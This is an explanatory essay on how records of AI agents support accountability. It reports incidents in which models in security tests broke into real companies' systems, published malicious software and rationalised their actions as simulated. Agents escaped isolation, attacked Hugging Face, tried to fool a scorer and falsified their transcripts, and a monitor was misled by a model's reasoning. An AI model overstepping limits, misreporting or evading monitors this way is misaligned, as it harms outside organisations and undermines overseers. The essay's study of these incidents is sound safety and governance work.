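The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a test machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the systems of a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into the system of an unrelated company.

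In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their stated reasoning, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It found that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could do harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

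The July report already contained a reason to doubt that Mythos 5 believed the internet it was using was simulated. Early in its run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic reported all this and still accepted that the model believed its conclusion.

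### What the model wrote and what it could recognise

In the September investigation, investigators worked mainly by reading each action together with the reasoning before it. But as Anthropic acknowledges, models don't always write down everything they are thinking.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence it received as a sign of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. Anthropic showed each tool output, without the rest of the log, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the signs but rarely did so during the run.

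The two figures are not fully comparable, because the separate copies were answering a direct question and had not read Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may come from the model trusting that statement. But when Anthropic questioned the model at different points in the run, its willingness to admit possible harm changed even though the statement stayed the same.

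### Pausing the run to ask a question

To do this, an investigator cuts off the log at a chosen point, adds a question from a human and lets the model answer. The model has only the text it had at that moment. This avoids one problem with asking the loan agent in month 14, when the file already contains the refusal and the complaint. But the answer is still text that the model did not write during the run.

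Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

Part of the change coincided with *compaction*, in which software shortens an agent's earlier text so that the agent can keep working. The rate fell to almost zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. An investigator who asked at only one point could have reached very different conclusions about what the model believed, depending on when they asked.

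The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic calls the effect small, but takes it as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with humans. An agent writing an account for a regulator might suppress them too.

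When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

Anthropic argues that when two of a model's answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of its beliefs. The model may also have had no settled belief to report. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

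The wording of the question also matters, since the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" The bank would face this problem if it paused its agent's log after the account system's reply and asked how many months of statements had arrived. An answer of "five" would show that the agent could count the statements, but not that it had noticed the gap on the morning of the refusal, because the question would draw its attention to the gap.

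### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also used resampling to test whether the models' stated reasons had caused their actions, and had another model judge the reruns. Sometimes a Claude model simulated the tools so that a rerun could continue for several steps.

| Model | Change to the log | Result across reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Wrote that the target might be real in 88%, up from about 11%; still acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
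| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route; looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced with a fictional one | Stopped in 0%, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | Stopped in 100%, up from 5.5% |
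| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business several years old | Engaged with the real site in about 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Engaged in about 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | Engaged in 0% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. If Mythos 5 had acted because it believed the internet was simulated, it should have acted less often once it wrote that the internet might be real, but its actions did not change. Belief may still have had some influence, because an outright statement that the host was real did stop it from publishing the package, though that statement may also have worked partly as an instruction to stop.

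For Opus 4.7, the important factor was permission. The model's reasoning stated that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the model was authorised, 75% of its answers were yes. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it and whether this covered a real company's live system, every answer acknowledged that it had no permission. The resampling supports the view that assumed permission mattered, because evidence that the business was real made almost no difference, while the notice about access made a large difference.

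Resampling also made the internal research model's behaviour look less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop once it recognised a real company as a cause for cautious optimism. But in reruns of up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, however, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

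A log records one outcome, and an investigator can't tell from it alone whether that outcome was typical. In the case of the plumber's loan, if the agent divided by six in nearly every rerun, the bank would have a systematic fault to repair. If it did so in one rerun out of 50, the refusal would be just as wrong, but the plumber would have been unlucky.

One weakness of resampling is that edited text and simulated tool replies don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. Another is that a rerun starts with everything the model has already done, which can push it to continue. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Investigators could therefore get different results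 depending on where they restart the run and where they make an edit.

Anthropic also used the logs to see what other models would have done in the same position, much as a court might ask what another careful doctor would have done. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 declined every time. On the internal research model's log, however, Opus 5 hardly ever declined. The comparison is rough because the other models were continuing text that a different model had written, and only for one turn.

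Anthropic also built simulated exercises that models could work through from the beginning, so that the results would not depend on another model's past actions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5. But in every such run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. This time the model was right, so the result does not establish how the models would behave on the real internet.

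### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also had access to the models, so it could examine their activations as well as their words. One tool turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. Another measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description suggested that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing of the kind. The second tool found signs of words expressing doubt at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

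These results fit the idea that the model had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive. The first tool can produce false details, and the second measures only single words. The descriptions can also be ambiguous. Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this may refer only to the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

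Anthropic says it trusts the stated reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is debatable, since stated reasoning had misled the company in July, while resampling measures a model's behavior and so does not depend on what the model says about itself. Language models also did much of the grading, and people could not check all of it. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between edited and unedited logs than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict would usually affect both.

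### A training decision that the log could not show

Investigators could not have fully explained from the log alone why Mythos 5 was worse than other models, because part of the cause was its training. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible to finish properly and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

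Anthropic now thinks that removing those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, it trained a version with more such tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The company still could not find a single root cause.

For accountability, the decision to release a particular version may matter more than anything the model wrote. People made that decision before the incident, and their reasons were in test results and staff feedback. In the plumber's case, a regulator with only the bank's trace would not know whether the supplier had made a similar choice about how its model handles missing data.

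### A monitor that accepted the model's story

After the incidents, Anthropic checked whether its offline monitor, which uses a language model to review transcripts after a run, would have caught them. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

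Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July. A reader who accepts the model's description of its situation can be misled even with more time than a live monitor has. The loan officer with a minute and the regulator with months could both read "average over six months" and assume that six statements had arrived. They would do better to look at what the account system returned before reading the agent's reasoning.

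Removing the reasoning altogether would not be safe, however. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. The monitor flagged none of the model's tool calls or results. The harm was hard to recognise from the actions because a break-in looks much the same in an exercise as in real life. It may be best to review a trace both with and without the reasoning, and to look closely where the two reviews differ.

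### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic had stored these transcripts for months before anyone noticed the incidents they recorded. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected the activity.

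The search had used an AI agent to find transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, and it missed a batch. Anthropic found the missing batch in August, when it was assembling transcripts for METR to investigate. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. The model had tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the testing software stopped the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times.

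Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many others the search missed. Claude's review may also have missed incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning had persuaded a language model before.

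A less severe case came to light a month later. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

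| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | 9 September |
| The first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 7 October at the latest | 9 October |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped such cases into four categories. In one category, the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. But Fortune reports that the police, who identified themselves, called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving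 families.

In Bovens's terms, Anthropic was the actor, and no forum could question it about these events until it had read its own logs and told someone. Complete and unaltered records made no difference during those months. The bank could be in the same position if it first looked at the plumber's file when the regulator's letter arrived. To find the problem sooner, the bank would have to check the statement count in every file, because a search for errors would miss it.

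A log held by someone outside the company also helps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos 5, and in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

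The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search was much larger. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

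The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they reconstructed how the attack developed and who had coordinated it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking in to steal the solutions to a security test. From these records, METR concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

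The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but agents expected one and looked for ways to falsify their logs. They found a way to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries of this kind. Those it found were all small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

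The agents showed little sign of falsifying their reasoning, and often wrote openly about their plans to cheat. With Mythos 5, the record of actions was accurate but the reasoning was misleading, whereas in the OpenAI logs the reasoning was often revealing and some of the recorded actions were false. An investigator therefore can't decide in advance which part of a trace to trust, and needs a copy of the tool's own log to settle a conflict.

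METR also lacked some of what Anthropic had used. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could not question that model or rerun it from a point in the log, so they could not test its written reasons by changing the evidence it was given. Shutting down a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it removes a source of evidence unless investigators can still use the model under controlled conditions.

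Other evidence was missing or uncertain:

| Gap in the record | Consequence |
|---|---|
| On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that agents had been using to exchange messages, which by its account erased the earlier ones | METR saw only one transcript from before that date |
| Transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions | METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones |
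| Restarts of the agents' working environments wiped some recent activity | METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran it | METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not exclude it |

The first of these gaps came from an attempt to fix a security problem. A bank could make the same mistake by deleting the old data while repairing its account system after the plumber's complaint.

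The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

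METR says this left it less confident than it would be about a simpler incident, though it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Its agreed scope excluded some questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also could not explain why many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time on 12 July.

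Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR has since published a review by Jurkovic and colleagues of part of Anthropic's risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject. By early December, METR did not appear to have published findings on the incidents. The September diagnosis therefore remains Anthropic's account of its own models. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check how the company interpreted the model's words, but they would need access to the model to repeat the experiments.

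## What must by law be kept, and who controls the record?

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves which logs to keep and which outsiders could read them. A bank has less freedom, because the law requires it to keep some lending records and to give applicants reasons for its decisions. These duties are separate, since the bank could store a complete log of its decision to refuse the plumber without ever explaining it to him, or send him a clear explanation and then delete the data behind it.

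### Duties to log

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. This would cover a self-employed plumber who borrows in his own name, but probably not one who borrows through a company.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The log must cover events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

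Article 12 doesn't settle whether a loan agent's log must contain the replies from the agent's tools, and it doesn't mention recording the agent's reasons or protecting the log from alteration. The bank could argue that times and error messages are enough. The regulator could reply that a log without the account system's data can't reveal a risk to applicants. Technical standards might settle the question, but they are late.

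The provider and the deployer of an AI system must both keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for the *provider*, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* gives the rule for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

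A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them eight months before the regulator's letter. Six months is hard to defend as a suitable period for a loan decision that people can challenge much later, but the logs would probably be gone before anyone made that argument.

Both articles apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If a supplier sells the bank a finished loan agent, the supplier is the provider and must keep the logs it controls. If the bank builds the agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name, the bank is probably both provider and deployer. The company renting out the model would then hold the model's raw reasoning, and may have no duty under these articles to keep it.

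These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

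Suppose the bank refuses the plumber's loan in December 2026 and the regulator writes in February 2028. The logging rules would apply by then, but deleting the log in the summer of 2027 would not have broken them. If the bank was still using the same agent in 2028, the rules might not apply to that agent. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, though the amendment doesn't settle this.

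The amendment also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order a company to retain data and to provide access to its AI systems and explanations of them. A retention order can preserve only data that still exists. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the office's remit covers systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and AI in very large online platforms.

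In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required lenders to keep credit files since long before AI agents existed. A lender must keep the application, the recorded information used to assess it and the notice it sent for 25 months for consumer credit, or 12 months for small-business credit such as a van loan. An American bank could therefore have discarded the plumber's file two months before the letter arrived, unless it already knew of an investigation. While the file existed, it would have had to contain the five statements because the agent used them, a requirement that Article 12 does not clearly impose.

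### Duties to explain

Regulation B also requires a lender to notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or, in some cases, tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just cite its internal standards or a low score. The official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered", which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

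The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can require more. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises Case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It might help to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test measures.

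This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the bank could point out that its loan officer had the power to overrule the agent. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the officer only opened the message for eight seconds and let the refusal stand, her review might not be enough to exempt the decision from the rule. A record of what she did would therefore affect the plumber's rights as well as her own position.

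Article 86 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Act separately requires the deployer to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them; otherwise, they might not know to ask for an explanation.

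The right in Article 86 is of no practical use yet. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that Article 86 may apply before the high-risk rules, but that no system counts as high-risk until those rules do apply. Article 86 also covers only cases where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR. It could still matter where an officer actually makes the decision and the agent's output is one of several considerations.

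Suppose the bank told the plumber only that his income was insufficient for the amount he requested:

| Rule | What the bank must explain | Would that sentence be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for the refusal | Probably, because it names the factor the agent used |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | The procedure actually applied, and which personal data went into it and how | Almost certainly not, because it omits the division of five months' income by six |
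| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not, because it doesn't mention the agent |

The American notice would give the plumber a reason while he could still easily reapply, but that reason could hide the mistake. He would have to ask for the European explanation, which could reveal the mistake only if the bank still had the data. If he asked in month 14 and the log was gone, the bank could describe how its agent usually works, but not what it did with his application. A bank that takes its duty to explain seriously therefore has to keep more data, and for longer, than the logging rules clearly require.

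### Reasons given when the decision was made

In *SEC v. Chenery*, decided on 1 February 1943, the US Supreme Court reviewed a financial regulator's refusal to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The regulator had based its refusal on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the Court found that they did not support it. The regulator also defended the refusal by citing its experience with reorganisations, which its original order had not relied on. The Court judged the order only on the grounds the regulator had given when it acted, and sent the case back.

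The rule binds government agencies, not private banks, but it is a sensible way to treat an explanation given at the time of a decision. Under the rule, the bank would have to defend its refusal on the basis of the plumber's income. If it found an unpaid debt in month 14, it might be justified in refusing a new application, but it could not use the debt to justify the old refusal.

*Chenery* determines which reason an agency must defend, but doesn't establish that this reason motivated its officials. American courts usually avoid asking what officials privately thought. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the government said it needed to add a citizenship question to the census to enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request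 it, so the Court rejected the reason as contrived. Similarly, a regulator would still have to test the loan agent's explanation against other evidence.

The protection can also be short-lived. After *Chenery*, the regulator reached the same result for new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. If the plumber got his refusal overturned because of the missing statement, the bank could reconsider his application and refuse it for a different reason.

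The other case, *Palmer v. Hoffman*, was about evidence. US courts generally exclude statements made outside court when a party offers them as proof that they are true, but they make an exception for routine business records that someone with knowledge of the events made at about the time they happened. A company relies on such records for its own work, so it has a reason to keep them accurate.

In *Palmer*, a train hit a car at a crossing, and two days later the train's driver gave a railway official a statement about the accident. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because such statements were mainly useful for lawsuits, not for running a railway. The railway took them routinely, but if that were enough to admit them, any company could manufacture evidence in its own favour by regularly taking such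 statements.

An account that the bank requests from its agent after the regulator's letter is much like the driver's statement. The message from the morning of the refusal deserves more trust, because the officer relied on it in her work and a misleading message could have lost the bank a good customer. This is a reason to use the same explanation for live oversight and for the record. If the agent wrote an explanation for every file but nobody read it until a dispute, it would be routine in form only, like the stock phrases in medical charts.

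### Proposals on machine-generated evidence

The hearsay rule covers out-of-court statements by people, and US courts often treat purely automatic output as outside it. A party offering such output as evidence may then avoid the test for business records, and the opposing party can't question a model under oath. Courts still require evidence that an item is what the party claims it is. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify that a digital copy matches the original by comparing the two files' hash values.

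Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would fill part of this gap. It would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert, and that output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The judge could admit the output only if it was based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Because of the steps still required, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

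The proposal probably wouldn't much affect a log entry showing that five statements arrived, because such an entry isn't an expert opinion. It would matter if the bank had a newer model analyse the file in month 14 and offered the analysis to prove why the old agent had divided by six. The bank would then have to show that the model could reliably answer such a question, and the evidence on stated reasoning gives plenty of reasons to doubt that it could. A drawback is that the rule might encourage parties to offer a model's conclusions without an expert whom the other side can question.

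### When one side holds the evidence

These legal tests help only when the evidence reaches the court. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver of a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was reaching for his phone when the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

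Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent video and sensor data about it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla later maintained it could not find the data. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and found evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyer acknowledged that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had deliberately hidden anything.

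In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. The verdict also depended on the design of Autopilot and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so it is unclear how much the dispute over the data influenced the jury. But the plaintiffs could obtain the data independently only because police had kept the car's computer and an expert could still read it. The plumber has no device to examine, so if the bank or its supplier reported that a log did not exist, he would have little chance of proving otherwise.

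The British Post Office's records caused harm because courts trusted them too much. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors won convictions against more than 900 people, mostly for theft or false accounting, after the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office repeatedly denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely. In 2019, the High Court in London found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could insert, change or delete transactions without the branch manager's knowledge. Some inserted transactions could look like the manager's own. The court also found that software errors could create false shortfalls.

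English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Branch managers who disputed the figures from a machine that seemed impartial could not easily get that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the detailed data and the records of known faults.

The loan officer could end up in the same position if the bank's log contains the entry "officer checked statements" under her login, but an administrator or the agent's supplier can write entries in her name. She would need to know who could write to the log that morning, and ideally have her own copy of the record of her actions that neither the bank nor the supplier could change.

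### Reasons not to keep everything

Keeping records for longer puts the privacy of the people in them at greater risk. The plumber's bank statements show where he shops, which customers paid him and perhaps what he spends on medicine. The bank would also have to keep the statements of thousands of applicants who will never complain, and a thief could steal them all at once. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. It allows retention for legal obligations and legal claims, so the bank could justify keeping loan files for several years, but not indefinitely in case they become useful.

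This conflict became public in a copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted to see whether the model had reproduced their articles. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days, objected that it would now have to store conversations that users believed were gone. Most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order did not cover business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, or developers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

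OpenAI's duty to preserve new output ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to retain what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. A sample like this is a reasonable compromise for measuring how often a model does something. A regulator could use one to investigate whether the loan agent treats self-employed people differently, but it would probably not include the plumber's file.

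The order also could not recover conversations that OpenAI had already deleted. If the bank's own log is incomplete, nobody has a second copy once the supplier has deleted its records. The bank may still see the supplier's short retention period as an advantage, and may even have asked the supplier to store nothing so that customers' data stays confidential.

Companies also have a legal reason to delete records early. Under US law, the duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Before that, it can generally follow its normal deletion schedule. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court observed that companies commonly adopt such schedules partly to keep information from others, including the government. A bank may have the same motive, since a log of the division by six could support claims from every applicant with a missing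 statement. Aviation rules ease a similar fear by restricting how others can use cockpit recordings, but such limits suit lending records less well because those records exist partly so that someone can hold the bank responsible. A fixed legal minimum for record-keeping is a better remedy for lending, because a careful bank then takes on no more risk than its competitors.

### Who may see a record that exists

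A company may keep a complete record and still refuse to show it on the grounds that it contains trade secrets. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that if Dun & Bradstreet believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which would weigh the customer's interests against the company's. A national rule that generally denied access in such cases would breach the GDPR.

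AI developers have more control over what outside reviewers publish. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The following month, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

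According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the material was confidential and could help rival developers make faster progress. This is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models faster could help its competitors do the same. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached its conclusions. That matters more than usual here because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

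Readers know more than they would if Anthropic had made the cuts silently, even though they can't see the evidence itself. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had similar terms. In that review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

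The difference between the public and private versions of that risk report shows what a reviewer with access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveats that this was more likely too high than too low and that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was compatible with this figure, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower one.

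Anthropic's redactions concerned its research methods. The plumber has a stronger claim to see the evidence because he is asking about a decision that affected him. The bank may still have good reasons to withhold some of the trace, such as protecting its fraud checks or the supplier's instructions to the model. Under the approach in C-203/22, the bank would give the disputed material to the authority or court, which would decide what he could see. He could then learn, without seeing the rest of the agent's instructions, that it had divided five months of income by six.

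## Can a record for later take the place of understanding at the time?

A complete record could show the plumber why the bank refused him, even if nobody at the bank understood the refusal on the day. If that is good enough, the bank could stop paying an officer to read the agent's messages and spend the money on better logs. The case for doing so runs as follows:

1. Agents act faster, and in greater volume, than people can follow.
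2. People who read a record later have more time and better tools.
3. The prospect of a review improves conduct.
4. Effort should therefore go into records, and less of it into live explanation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) support the first step in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that agents produce plans, actions and reasoning faster than overseers can meaningfully review them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that close oversight can be so burdensome that it cancels out the benefit of having an autonomous agent.

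For the second step, Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor can combine evidence from several systems after the event. For this purpose, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes "decision journals" that store an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, along with any human overrides.

The third step comes from the theory of deterrence, in which punishment works by making offenders lose more than they gain. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) comes closest to the conclusion. It argues that a company can deploy AI quickly if it records who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened, because the company "can defend every decision". But such a record presupposes that somebody could have overruled the model, and Mitchell and colleagues want much more support for live overseers.

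### Speed and volume

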